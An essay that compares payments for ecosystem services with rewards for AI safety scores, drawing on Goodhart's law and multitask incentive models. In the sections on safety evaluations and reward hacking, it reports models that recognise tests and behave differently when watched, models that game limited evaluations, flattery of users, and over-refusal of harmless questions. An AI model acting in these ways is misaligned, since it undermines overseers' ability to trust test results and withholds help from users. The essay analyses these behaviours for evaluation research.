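# Paying for AI safety scores: what payments for ecosystem services do and do not predict

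## What are payments for ecosystem services, and what is an AI safety score?

Payments for ecosystem services (PES) are transfers to people who manage land, meant to get them to protect or supply benefits that nature provides to others. For example, a power company might pay farmers to keep the hillside above its dam wooded, or a government might pay forest owners by the hectare. Costa Rica has run a national scheme since 1996, and economists have long argued over what the payments achieve. AI safety scores, which are newer, are the numerical or pass/fail results of tests on AI systems. Companies and governments already use them when deciding whether to release a model. Like buyers of ecosystem services, the insurers, funders and buyers who reward these scores will have to measure something other than the result they want.

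### The market definition and the broad one

Ecosystem services are the benefits that people obtain from ecosystems, such as timber, clean water, flood control, carbon storage and places to walk. Landholders often receive little of this benefit themselves. A farmer who clears a slope gains a field, but silt washes down to people downstream and the carbon released affects everyone. Economists call such effects on outsiders externalities. *Designing payments for environmental services in theory and practice* (Engel, Pagiola and Wunder, 2008) describes a remedy, which is to pay landholders more than they give up but less than the service is worth to those who receive it.

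Their definition, which Sven Wunder proposed in 2005, treats PES as a voluntary transaction in which at least one buyer purchases a well-defined service from at least one provider, and pays only if the provider secures the service. Economists call that last requirement conditionality. The definition also lets the buyer purchase "a land use likely to secure that service", so even this strict version allows payment for a proxy.

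Most schemes use the stand-in. A scheme can pay for a measured outcome, such as tons of carbon stored or young animals born (results-based payment), or for things done, such as hectares conserved, trees planted or hours spent clearing invasive plants (practice-based payment). A practice-based scheme should check both whether the landholder kept the contract and whether the land use produces the service. Engel and colleagues report that many programmes never make the second check.

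There are decent reasons to pay this way. Wunder (2014), in *Revisiting the concept of payments for environmental services*, imagines landowners whose pay depends on how much sediment reaches a river. A storm could fill the river with mud even if they managed their slopes well, so they would bear the risk of the weather. Wunder therefore rewrote the definition so that payment depends on following "agreed rules of natural resource management" that are meant to provide the service.

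Muradian, Corbera and colleagues (2010), in *Reconciling theory and practice*, defined PES more widely, as any transfer of resources between social actors that aims to bring land-use decisions into line with the social interest in managing natural resources. They pointed out that most real schemes fail the market test because water users may not know that their bills include a payment to farmers, nobody has established how the land use affects the service, and monitoring is loose or absent. They argued that a definition that excludes most cases is flawed. Wunder replied that their definition includes nearly everything, even taxes and fines, and that the phrase "the social interest" makes a hoped-for result part of the definition.

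Wunder has the stronger argument about precision. But anyone asking whether payment favours measurable services needs the broad definition, at least for collecting cases. A survey limited to strict PES would find that the money goes to well-defined services, because the strict definition excludes all others.

### Tons of carbon and vaguer goods

Muradian and colleagues sort schemes by three criteria. The importance of the economic incentive is how much the money influences what people do with their land, compared with custom, law or conviction. The directness of the transfer is the extent to which the people who benefit pay providers themselves. The degree of commodification is how clearly the scheme defines what it pays for as a measurable, tradable unit. The cases they place on these scales differ a good deal.

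| Scheme | Importance of the incentive | Directness of the transfer | Degree of commodification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salinity credits, Australia | High | High: private parties trade with each other | High: salinity prevented |
| Reforestation for carbon credits, China | High: landholders would probably not replant without it | Lower: a World Bank fund, municipalities and logging companies stand in between | High: carbon stored |
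| National forest programme, Costa Rica | Lower: the law already restricts clearing | Lower: the state is the buyer | Lower: forest cover, standing for a loosely specified bundle of services |
| Community forest payments, Mexico | Small: communities would probably conserve anyway | Very low: some or all of the money goes into collective projects | Very low: closer to a reward for stewardship |

The ton of carbon is at one end of the commodification scale, as an output that a buyer can acquire in known quantities. At the other end, the good is "fuzzy" and is defined by inputs and shared beliefs about what those inputs do. Many watershed schemes rest on the belief that more forest means more and cleaner water, which the hydrological evidence does not always support. Muradian and colleagues do not necessarily see this as a fault, since acting on a plausible belief can be a sensible precaution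 where proof is expensive.

Hectares of forest are easy to count, but Costa Rica's payment left vague how much water, biodiversity or carbon came with each one. A measure can be precise even when its connection to what people care about is an assumption.

Payments for ecosystem services (PES) also involve less commodification than critics sometimes fear. Farley and Costanza (2010), in *Payments for ecosystem services*, argue that payments do not require commodification. Hahn, McDermott and colleagues (2015), in *Purposes and degrees of commodification*, find some degree of it in every ecosystem-service policy, but they classify most PES as government compensation, much like a subsidy, with no attempt to put a monetary value on nature.

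The 2010 framework describes how clearly schemes define their goods, but it does not show that unmeasured services go unpaid. That claim needs separate evidence, and Costa Rica's programme is a reason not to assume it. The programme recognises four services (greenhouse-gas mitigation, water protection, biodiversity and scenic beauty) and paid out about $675 million between 1997 and 2023, according to the OECD's *Biodiversity-positive subsidies and payments for ecosystem services*, so loosely defined services can evidently attract public money. In 2024 the programme moved up the commodification scale, though it still pays by the hectare. Each year it now pays a base of about $40 a hectare for greenhouse-gas mitigation and biodiversity, a further $30 for either water protection or additional biodiversity benefits, and about $100 in total where land provides both extras.

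### What a safety evaluation measures

A safety evaluation is a test meant to show how dangerous or how reliably safe an AI system is, and the result is the system's safety score. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as standardised tests on a fixed set of tasks. Others are red-teaming exercises, in which people or automated systems act as adversaries and adapt their attacks to the system being tested.

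A refusal test gives a model requests that it should refuse. For its 2026 model GPT-5.6, OpenAI used Production Benchmarks, a set of conversations representative of difficult examples from real use and built around cases that its existing models handled badly. The main metric, "not_unsafe", records whether the model avoided output that OpenAI's policies disallow. A high score means that the model kept to one company's rules on one collection of hard prompts, though people take it to mean that the model will not help users do harm. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. A model that refused every request would get full marks, so a sensible tester also counts refusals of harmless requests.

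In a dangerous-capability test, a low score is reassuring. Testers may, for instance, give a model tasks that require the skills used in cyberattacks and count how many it completes. A low score is taken as a sign that the model can't give an attacker much help, but it could also mean that the testers failed to draw out what the model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that failing to find a risk through red-teaming does not show that the risk is low.

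Agent tests evaluate systems that take actions, such as running code or using a web browser, as well as answer questions. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra acts more safely in this setting than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol when someone makes a harmful request, such as asking for help with planning a violent attack or committing fraud. Readers use such results to predict how a model will behave with real tools and users, but the prediction may be wrong if the model recognises the test and behaves differently because of it. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Apollo Research, an outside tester, which found that Claude 4.6 often put such recognition into words. Apollo concluded that its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues what its developers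 intend.

Even without that complication, a clean result is much better evidence against a high failure rate than against a low one. Suppose a model passes 1,000 independent prompts without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1 in 100, this would happen about once in 23,000 tries, so the tester can all but rule that rate out. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, it would happen 99 times in 100, so the clean run gives almost no reason to think the flaw absent. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates the rate of harm above which a benchmark of modest size can certify a model to a stated standard, and below which no passive benchmark of feasible size can. That rate is inversely proportional to the number of prompts, so a harm ten times rarer needs a test roughly ten times longer, which is discouraging for rare catastrophes.

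A safety score is therefore more like the hectare of forest that Costa Rica pays for than an ideal ton of carbon. Anyone can read the score, but its link to harm in the world depends on assumptions about which prompts matter, how often they occur and whether the model behaves the same outside the test.

### Target, proxy and baseline

The target is what the payer wants, such as a stable climate, clean water, or an AI system that does no serious harm. The proxy is the measurable quantity that the payer rewards instead. Tree cover may be a fair proxy for clean water across a region where nobody pays for either. Once a government pays for tree cover, landholders have a reason to plant whatever grows fastest wherever land is cheapest, and tree cover may no longer indicate clean water.

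Goodhart's law is the general form of this observation. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked about monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone relies on it "for control purposes". *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of AI agents, quotes the line and lists four mechanisms behind it. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Here "target" refers to the proxy, not the underlying goal.

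Measuring what a payment achieved also requires a baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without it. Additionality is the part of the outcome that the payment caused. If a government pays an owner to keep 100 hectares of forest and 90 would have stood anyway, the additionality is 10 hectares. Nobody can observe the 90, so baselines are open to dispute, and sellers of carbon credits can issue more than the real benefit justifies (over-crediting). A scheme can run smoothly and still have almost no additionality. Wunder notes that impact evaluations of the Costa Rican programme suggested it may have had very little. This is partly why Wunder leaves additionality out of the definition of PES. If it were included, nobody could call a scheme PES until evaluators had reported their findings.

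The same idea applies to AI in two places. A payer who rewards a developer for a good safety score needs to know how safe the model would have been without the reward. And a test of whether a model can assist an attack does not show how much it adds to what people could do on their own. A randomised trial can estimate that by giving only some participants access to the AI, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out.

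### Three claims that people run together

The complaint that payment favours what can be counted contains three claims.

The funding claim is that money goes to what can be measured. We can test it against budgets and prices. It could be true even if nothing has gone wrong, for instance if the measurable services are also the most valuable, or if checking the others would cost more than they are worth.

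The drift claim is that a measure tracks its target less closely once payment depends on it. Testing this claim requires an independent measurement of the target to compare with the paid measure, both before and after payments began.

The harm claim is that the target ends up worse off than it would have been without the payment. It is by far the strongest of the three claims, and testing it requires a baseline. One reason to take it seriously is what economists call the multitask problem, in which rewarding a measurable task draws effort away from a valuable one that is hard to measure.

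Drift does not entail harm, and there is a mathematical demonstration of this. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the proxy M as the goal G plus a discrepancy ξ, so that M = G + ξ. They represent optimisation by keeping only the cases in which M exceeds a threshold m, and then raising m. Let G and ξ follow bell curves centred on zero, with variances *a* and *b* and covariance *c*, where *a* is larger than *b*. For high thresholds,

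expected goal ≈ (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*) × *m*

With *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, raising the threshold by one point adds about two-thirds of a point of real progress. But among the cases that remain, the correlation between goal and proxy falls towards zero, so the measure becomes less able to distinguish good cases from better ones even as the goal keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign Goodhart's law. In the weak form, the expected goal stays below a ceiling that is lower than its maximum, however high the proxy goes. In the strong form, the goal falls to its minimum. In their example of the strong form, the discrepancy is extreme fairly often, and mostly when the goal is low, so selecting for very high scores selects for bad outcomes.

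The model leaves out adversaries, but people paid for a score can manipulate it. The model shows that the drift claim and the harm claim are logically separate, but not how often each is true. The same separation appears in ordinary carbon accounting. A forest project that sells credits for 100 tons of carbon but saves only 20 has overstated its work fivefold, yet the atmosphere is still 20 tons better off, provided that no buyer used any of the credits as permission to emit.

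Harm can also occur without drift. Wunder imagines water users who pay farmers upstream to stop clearing steep slopes. The farmers comply and the water improves, but they clear a more remote forest instead, the only home of certain birds. The scheme has met the water users' target, but a society that cared more about the birds would call it a loss. Whether the target ends up worse off depends on whose target it is, and in AI safety a developer, an insurer and the public may each have a different one.

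## Why would payment pull effort towards what can be measured?

Economists study the multitask problem with a model in which a principal wants some work done and an agent does it. The agent decides how much effort to put into each part of the work, while the principal sees only the measured results. In early versions the agent had a single task, and the drawback of paying for results was that the agent bears the risk of bad luck and expects compensation for it, as Wunder saw in paying by sediment. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the agent several tasks and found a further drawback, which remains even when the measurement is perfect.

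### Two tasks, one of them measurable

Their main example is a teacher who divides effort between basic skills, which standardised tests measure, and higher-order thinking, which the tests don't measure. The school pays a fixed salary plus a rate α for each point of measured performance, and the teacher weighs the pay against the personal burden of the effort.

The teacher puts more effort into basic skills until the added burden matches the added pay. Higher-order thinking earns no extra pay, so the teacher works on it only until more effort would become a burden. The teacher may still put some effort into it, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do some work for its own sake. If drilling arithmetic tires the teacher, an hour of open discussion becomes more of a burden. In that case, when the school raises α, the teacher drills more and discusses less, without any dishonesty.

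A sensible school allows for this when it sets the rate. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best one:

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ is the value to the school of one more unit of effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the value of one more unit on higher-order thinking. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how fast each kind of effort grows more burdensome as the teacher does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much effort on one adds to the burden of the other. The teacher therefore drops C₁₂/C₂₂ units of unpaid effort for each extra unit of paid effort. The top line is the value gained on the measured task minus the value lost on the other.

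Suppose an extra unit of drilling is worth 1 to the school and displaces half a unit of discussion. If a unit of discussion is also worth 1, the top line is 0.5 and some payment makes sense. If it is worth 2, the top line is zero, and the school should pay nothing for test scores, however accurate the tests are. If it is worth 3, the school would ideally fine the teacher for good scores. But a teacher can get bad scores on purpose, so in practice the best rate is again zero.

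The denominator of the formula reflects the older worry about risk, where r is the teacher's dislike of risk and σ² is the noise in the test. A noisier test calls for a lower payment rate, but only the numerator determines whether paying for scores is worthwhile at all.

C₁₂ can also be negative, which makes the two efforts complements. For example, pupils who have mastered the basics may be easier to lead in discussion. Paying for the measurable task then also helps the unmeasured one, so the best rate is higher than it would be if only basic skills mattered. Whether paying for carbon takes effort away from wildlife or adds to it depends on how foresters work, which theory alone can't settle.

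In Holmstrom and Milgrom's most extreme result, a homeowner can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time, but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. Time spent on one task is taken from the other, so with any bonus for punctuality, however small, the contractor attends only to finishing on time. With a fixed fee, the contractor has no reason to prefer either task and may as well do what the homeowner asks. The best contract therefore contains no bonus, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home-remodelling contracts seldom reward timely completion, while commercial building contracts, whose buyers can specify and check quality, often do.

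### Why past correlation is a poor guide

Baker (1992) showed in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* that contracts generally fall short of the ideal when the agent's pay depends on something other than the principal's objective. On Baker's account, a measure's value as a basis for pay depends on whether the actions that raise it also raise the target. A payer choosing a measure, though, will probably look at how well it has tracked the target so far.

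Baker later turned this into geometry, and Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, sets out the mathematics. List how much a unit of each possible action adds to the target, and call the list *d*. Make a second list, *y*, of how much each action adds to the measure. Treat the two lists as arrows. If all actions are equally costly and do not interact, and noise is no problem, the best payment on the measure secures this share of the greatest possible benefit:

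share = (*d*·*y*)² / ((*d*·*d*)(*y*·*y*))

This is the squared cosine of the angle between the arrows. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Suppose an AI developer is paid for its safety score and can do two kinds of work. A unit of real safety work adds 1 to safety and 1 to the score. A unit of rehearsal, meaning training on material that resembles the test, adds nothing to safety and 3 to the score. So *d* = (1, 0), *y* = (1, 3), and the share is one-tenth. The best rate of pay per point is also one-tenth of what a unit of safety is worth. If the payer instead offered the full value of a unit of safety for every point, the developer would do one unit of real work and three of rehearsal. Under Budde's cost function, that effort would cost 5 and produce a benefit of 1.

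Before anyone paid for the score, developers had no reason to rehearse, so scores were almost perfectly correlated with real safety work. The figure that makes the scheme fail, the 3, does not appear in those data. Similarly, a school test can be informative for years while teachers' pay does not depend on it.

Budde corrects Baker's formula, sometimes in the payer's favour. The relevant angle is between what the agent does and what the agent would ideally do, and it depends on how the tasks interact as well as on the measure. In Budde's example, a measure gives credit for two tasks although the principal values only one. Baker's formula puts the measure's alignment at one-half. But the second task makes the first easier to perform, so an ideal agent would do some of the second anyway, and the true figure is three-quarters.

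### What a distorted split costs

In a simple example, an agent divides 100 units of effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one. Each task yields the square root of the effort put into it, so returns diminish, and the payer values the two outputs equally. An even split produces the most total output, 14.1, with 7.07 from each task.

Now suppose payment makes the unmeasured task count half as much to the agent as the measured one. The agent does best by putting 80% of the effort into the measured task, which raises the measured score by 26% and lowers true value by 5%. If the unmeasured task counts a tenth as much, the measured task gets about 99% of the effort, the score rises by 41%, and true value falls by 23%.

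Shifting a little effort from the ideal split towards the measured task loses little value, because near that split a unit of effort is worth almost the same on either task. If the unmeasured task counts 95% as much as the measured one, value falls by about 0.03%. Someone who sees only the score can't tell a harmless distortion from a serious one, since gains of 26% and 41% both look like success.

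This assumes that the agent would have spent 100 units of effort without pay, and many agents would not. An agent who gave 25 units to each task without pay would produce 10. If payment raises the total to 100 units, the payer gets more than 10 under either of the distorted splits, and still gets 10 if the agent abandons the unmeasured task completely. Payment can therefore distort effort badly and still help, although the payer has to cover the cost of the extra effort.

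| Effort on measured / unmeasured task | Measured output, against an even split of 100 | Unmeasured output, against an even split of 100 | Value if outputs add | Value if outputs multiply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50, the ideal | same | same | 14.1 | 50 |
| 80 / 20 | +26% | −37% | 13.4 | 40 |
| 99 / 1 | +41% | −86% | 10.9 | 10 |
| 25 / 25, unpaid | −29% | −29% | 10 | 25 |

The last column is for a payer who needs both outputs together, as the homeowner did. For that payer, mild distortion still beats no payment, 40 to 25, but severe distortion is much worse than no payment. A bridge needs both good steel and rivets in this way, and an AI system may likewise need to resist both known attacks and new ones.

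How much total effort has to rise also depends on the split. If the outputs add, and payment causes an 80/20 split, the agent's total effort must rise from 50 to about 56 units to keep combined output the same. With a 99/1 split, it must rise to about 83. A claim that payment did harm therefore needs a baseline that includes how much effort the agent would have made unpaid.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

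The multitask model describes one way payment can make a measure misleading. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) explains the four mechanisms behind the law. All four concern a measure drifting from what it is meant to track, which need not cause harm.

In regressional failure, the proxy is the target plus random error, so picking the highest values selects for lucky errors as well as real quality. A carbon fund that buys from the forests with the highest estimated growth will buy from some whose surveyors happened to sample the densest corner. A company that licenses the best-scoring of twenty AI models will probably get one that is less safe than its score suggests. Every inexact measure has this flaw, but when the errors follow a bell curve, this is the benign case that Majka and El-Mhamdi calculated, and the buyer still does better than by choosing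 at random.

Extremal failure happens when selection reaches conditions in which the usual relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it can withstand. In ordinary woodland, more trees may well mean steadier streams, but trees planted as densely as the soil allows could take up so much water that the streams shrink. Similarly, ordinary AI models that refuse dangerous prompts more often probably give criminals less help, but a developer who pushes the refusal rate to its limit may end up with a model that refuses to answer a nurse's question about overdoses.

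In causal failure, the payer changes the proxy without changing the target. Thick trunks and rare fungi may occur together because both need an old forest. A government that fertilises young trees to thicken them gets thick trunks without the fungi. Similarly, careful AI developers may tend to write long safety reports and have few accidents. If a regulator demands long reports, careless developers will write them too.

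Adversarial failure requires another party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant recall the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill. A landowner who clears old woodland to earn a payment for replanting does much the same, and so does an AI developer who trains a model on questions like those in the test. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, adds a complication that forests don't have.

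Manheim and Garrabrant call an agent adversarial if the payer has shifted its aims towards the measure, even if the agent is not hostile, so the category includes the conscientious teacher who drills for the exam. The differences between the four types matter when someone proposes a remedy. More precise instruments reduce regressional error, but they do not stop the landowner with the chainsaw, who can exploit an exact measure just as well. Drawing test questions at random makes rehearsal harder, but it would not help the regulator who asked for long reports.

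### Distortion and noise in conservation payments

Zabel and Roe applied this theory to results-based conservation payments in *Optimal design of pro-conservation incentives* (2009). They compared four ways of paying and considered how distortion and risk should affect the strength of the incentive. Distortion is a difference between the measured service and the service the payer wants. The risk comes from factors outside the landholder's control, such as the weather, an example given in their working paper, *Performance Payments for Environmental Services* (2009).

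The two problems often pull in opposite directions. In Budde's version of the model, the share of the possible benefit that a payment secures is the alignment of the measure, calculated as above, multiplied by a factor for noise:

noise factor = 1 / (1 + rσ² / (*y*·*y*))

If a town on Wunder's muddy river wants clear water and pays upstream farmers according to the amount of sediment in the river, alignment is 1. Storms add noise to this measure, and if the term rσ² / (*y*·*y*) equals 1, the noise factor is one-half. The town could instead pay for tree cover on the slopes, which it can measure without noise but which has an alignment of only one-half. Each scheme secures half of the possible benefit. If the storms grow worse and the noise term doubles, the sediment scheme secures only a third, and the town should pay for trees. If farmers discover that they can plant on flat land that never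 eroded, the alignment of tree cover falls, and the town should go back to paying by sediment.

Derissen and Quaas (2013) reach a similar conclusion from a model of farmers who dislike risk. Uncertainty about nature favours paying for actions, while information that the farmer has but the regulator lacks favours paying for results. They therefore study how best to combine the two kinds of payment.

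*Outcomes and Determinants of Success of a Performance Payment Scheme* (Zabel, Bostedt and Engel, 2011) describes how the Swedish government pays villages of reindeer herders for results, measured by the number of carnivore offspring certified on their pastures. If it paid for a practice instead, such as keeping watch for poachers, herders would be paid for watching whether or not any cubs survived. In a later article, Zabel, Bostedt and Engel note that conventional schemes, which pay for inputs, may cause distortion for this reason.

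Paying for results does not remove distortion, though. A count of cubs measures only one result, so a payer who also cares about the herders' livelihoods or other species faces the multitask problem again, this time among outcomes instead of actions. Carbon is the result itself for a payer who wants a stable climate, but only a proxy for one who wants a healthy forest.

The AI counterpart of paying by sediment would be to pay developers more the less harm their systems do in use. This would match payment very closely to what payers want, but catastrophes are so rare that nearly every developer would receive the same amount whatever it did. Payers who worry about catastrophes therefore have a strong reason to pay for a score instead.

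### Is distortion inevitable in AI agents?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI systems themselves. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. They argue that it is a structural result of optimising any agent against a limited evaluation, and that developers cannot simply fix it like a bug.

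Their agent has a fixed budget of effort to spread over several dimensions of quality, only some of which the evaluation covers. Each dimension has a true weight *w* for the principal, and each covered dimension also has a weight *r* in the reward. A number λ, between 0 and 1, expresses how far the reward drives the agent's behaviour, as opposed to the principal's own goals. The distortion index D compares the weight that the agent in effect gives a dimension with the weight it should have:

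D = λ × *r*/*w* + (1 − λ) for a covered dimension

D = 1 − λ for an uncovered one

If the reward weights are correct (*r* = *w*) and λ is 0.5, D is 1 for covered dimensions and 0.5 for the others. With one dimension of each kind, these values give the 80/20 split from the worked example, and a λ of 0.9 gives the 99/1 split.

The index is useful because developers could calculate it before releasing a model. They often train with a reward model, a program that scores outputs, and can compute how strongly its score responds to each dimension, but they would have to estimate the true weights by asking experts or users. Wang and Huang use the index to explain why models flatter users. If raters could not always tell a pleasing error from an unwelcome truth, the reward model trained on their ratings gives too much weight to pleasing the user.

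Only the ranking of the index D is safe to use, because whether a dimension gets too much or too little effort depends on its D relative to the others. Wang and Huang state that a covered dimension with D below 1 gets too little effort, but it can get too much. If *w* = 1, *r* = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, the covered dimension has a D of 0.95 and the uncovered one 0.5. With square-root returns, the agent then gives the covered dimension 78 of its 100 units of effort, when the ideal is 50.

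Their proof that uncovered dimensions get less effort than they should is sound on its assumptions, but the claim that this is "inevitable" depends heavily on two of them. The first is that the budget is fixed, so every unit of effort put into the score is taken from something else. The second is that λ is above zero, so the score has at least some influence on the agent. These assumptions don't determine how large the distortion is. When λ is 0.05, it is inevitable but reduces the value by 0.03%. The proof also compares the agent's effort with an ideal allocation, which may be impossible for any payer to get, rather than with what would have happened without the reward. An agent that does twice as much work because of the reward can fall short of the ideal and still leave the principal better off.

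Wang and Huang also argue that the problem is worse for AI agents with many tools. Each pair of tools can interact, so 10 tools may bring 55 dimensions of quality and 100 tools 5,050. If testers can cover two dimensions per tool, their coverage drops from 36% to 4%. That seems a real problem for anyone who tests agents. But their further conclusion, that distortion grows without bound as coverage approaches zero, does not follow from their model. With correct reward weights, equal dimensions, square-root returns and λ at 0.5, the loss is 5% when the evaluation covers half of the dimensions and nearly 6% when it covers a third. The loss is only 0.5% when it covers one in a hundred, because so few dimensions are covered that the agent spends almost all its effort on the others, in the right proportions. The loss could be much larger if the few covered dimensions carried very large rewards.

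The agent in this model is an AI system in training. Applying the result to a company that gets cheaper insurance for a good safety score requires assuming that its safety budget is also fixed, but the discount might well enlarge that budget.

### What makes distortion large or small

The first question about any scheme is whether the same work serves both the measured and the unmeasured goal. Distortion should be large where a team has to choose between improving the score and looking for dangers that no test covers, and small where one activity does both. A ranger who keeps loggers out of a forest protects carbon and nesting birds on the same patrol, but a tree planter choosing between a fast-growing plantation and a mixed wood has to trade some carbon against some bird habitat.

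Payment distorts effort more when it is easy to raise the measure without improving the target, and when the payment is large compared with the agent's other reasons for doing good work. A modest payment to a conscientious agent should be fairly safe, because small distortions do so little harm. A large payment to an agent who cares about nothing else is dangerous, particularly if the unmeasured part of the work is essential. But payment can also achieve the most where the agent would otherwise have done very little.

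Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, whose pay depends less on results. A developer could similarly reward one team for its scores and pay another a fixed salary to look for unknown faults, provided it did not move staff from the second team to the first whenever a payer offered more for a score.

Ownership has a similar effect. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales revenue after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. They explain that a franchisee who neglects the restaurant loses part of its future value, so strong incentives to sell are less risky. A farmer who owns the land has a reason to look after its soil, whether or not anyone measures it, but no such reason to protect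 strangers downstream from floods. An AI developer stands to lose customers if its product fails in public, but it would suffer only part of the harm from a disaster that affected everyone. Neglect should therefore be worst for benefits that nobody measures and that go mainly to outsiders.

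## Do ecosystem schemes pay most for what is easiest to measure?

In the fullest count of payment schemes, water receives far more money than carbon, even though carbon is the ecosystem service buyers can measure best. A ton of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from. A cleaner river matters mainly to the people who live along it, and biodiversity has no agreed unit.

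### Where the money goes

The count dates from 2018, and researchers still rely on it. *Ecosystem services and the commodification of nature* (Martin-Ortega, Novo and colleagues, 2023) repeats its totals of more than 550 active programmes and $36 billion to $42 billion a year. The count uses data that Ecosystem Marketplace, a non-profit project that tracks conservation markets, had collected since 2005. It defines PES broadly, including government subsidies and the credits that some laws require property developers to buy.

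| Service | Programmes | Money | Usual unit of payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 387 | $24.7 billion (2015) | Land under an agreed use |
| Biodiversity and habitat | 120 | $2.5 billion to $8.4 billion a year | Area of habitat or length of stream, sometimes weighted for quality |
| Forest and land-use carbon | 48 | About $0.6 billion in carbon markets (2016), plus government funds | Ton of carbon dioxide |

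Water schemes received roughly 40 times as much as the forest carbon markets. China accounted for more than half of the water money, but the rest of the world's share was still many times the carbon figure. Among water schemes, those that trade credits based on a measure of water quality, such as salt or nutrients, handled about $22 million. Public subsidies for looking after watersheds came to $23.7 billion, more than a thousand times as much.

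The published total of $36 billion to $42 billion a year probably overstates what the world spends. Its parts reach that sum only if they include $8.1 billion of "readiness" money, which built up over several years, for REDD+, a United Nations framework under which richer countries pay tropical ones to reduce deforestation. Without it, the annual total is nearer $28 billion to $34 billion. Readiness money pays for the national strategies, monitoring systems and baselines that a country needs before it can be paid for results. By 2017, donors had paid only $218 million for actual reductions in emissions, so they had put far more money into preparing to measure carbon than into buying measured reductions.

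No newer count has the same scope. UNEP's *State of Finance for Nature 2026* (2026) estimates that $220 billion went to nature-based solutions in 2023, $197 billion of it from governments, but this includes ordinary public spending on parks, farming and wastewater. For private PES, its annex refers back to the 2023 edition. Its private finance figures are still a useful check. Biodiversity offsets, which compensate for habitat that a development destroys, received over $7 billion, while nature-based carbon markets received $1.3 billion. Eco-Business' *Asia is the world’s biggest spender on nature* reports that payments for ecosystem services came second to offsets. Down To Earth's *Every US dollar invested in protecting nature is matched by $30 spent* reports that the value of nature-based credits in voluntary carbon markets fell by 57% in 2023 as buyers grew wary of the projects behind them.

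The pattern is similar when we count schemes instead of dollars. The OECD cites a global analysis in which 44% of schemes concerned watersheds, 27% biodiversity, 17% several farmland services at once, and 11% climate mitigation.

The amount spent on each service depends in large part on who has a reason to pay and who can collect the money. City governments know where their water comes from, and water companies already send out bills. Quito, for example, adds 1% to monthly water bills and spends the money protecting the forests and grasslands upstream. China began its huge programmes after floods and droughts in the late 1990s convinced the government that deforestation was dangerous. Most offset buyers pay because they can't get a building permit otherwise. Voluntary forest carbon has a good unit of measurement but no buyers with a comparable reason to pay, and in the years before 2018 sellers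 offered many more credits than anyone wanted.

### Paying by the hectare

Most of the large schemes pay for land use, on the assumption that ecosystem services will follow. The United States Conservation Reserve Programme is meant to reduce soil erosion, improve water quality and create wildlife habitat. It paid farmers $1.8 billion in the 2023 financial year for practices on 22.9 million acres, according to the OECD's *Biodiversity finance instruments and mechanisms*. That is about $79 an acre for taking cropland out of production and planting cover on it. China's largest scheme pays farmers to stop ploughing steep slopes.

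Schemes described as rewarding outcomes often pay for practices too. In 2021, France launched a pilot that pays farmers for yearly outcomes across the whole farm. Its indicators often concern herbicide use, nitrogen management, grassland and soil cover, which mostly describe how the farmer works rather than what reaches the river. Hahn and colleagues point to a 2008 review in which Wunder and others found only one programme, the Swedish scheme for reindeer herders, that paid for measured units of the service delivered.

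Costa Rica is the best-known case of payment by the hectare. According to Muradian and colleagues, for most of its history the scheme paid the same rate for all forested land, whatever the land cost its owner to keep and however much service it provided. A flat rate pays as much for 100 hectares of forest on a slope above a town's reservoir as for 100 hectares on flat ground that drains into the sea, although only the first protects the town's water. It also appeals most to owners whose land has few other profitable uses, who may be the least likely to clear it.

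Owners sign five-year contracts that specify how they will use the land. An inspector can check compliance by looking at the forest, without sampling streams or counting birds. The programme's totals therefore measure contracts and land area, with 21,022 contracts and 1.46 million hectares between 1997 and 2023. The 2024 reform kept the hectare as the unit.

The size of the Costa Rican scheme's budget has little to do with measurement either. Over 90% of it comes from a tax on fossil fuels. The OECD reports that shrinking transfers have reduced new registrations since 2015, and that further cuts followed when people bought less fuel during the pandemic. If Costa Rica reaches its goal of net-zero emissions, the scheme will lose most of its current income no matter how well its forests do.

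The programme also shows how rough the global figures are. The 2018 count lists it under water, but could have listed it under carbon or biodiversity, because the programme did not pay separately for each service. The count records only $1.8 million for 2015, while the OECD puts the annual budget at $20 million to $25 million. The smaller figure is close to the revenue from the scheme's water levy, so the count may include only that part. Such errors matter when comparing individual programmes, but they are too small to overturn a fortyfold difference between water and carbon.

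### What watershed schemes take on trust

For a watershed payment to work, the money must change how people use the land, the new land use must change the river, and the change in the river must benefit someone downstream. Schemes usually inspect only the land use and assume the rest, in the belief that forest brings more and cleaner water.

This belief combines two claims, and one can be true when the other is false. Roots may hold soil on a slope and keep silt out of the river while the trees take up water that would otherwise have reached it. Paying for the same hectares of new forest could therefore help a town worried about silt but hurt one that is short of water.

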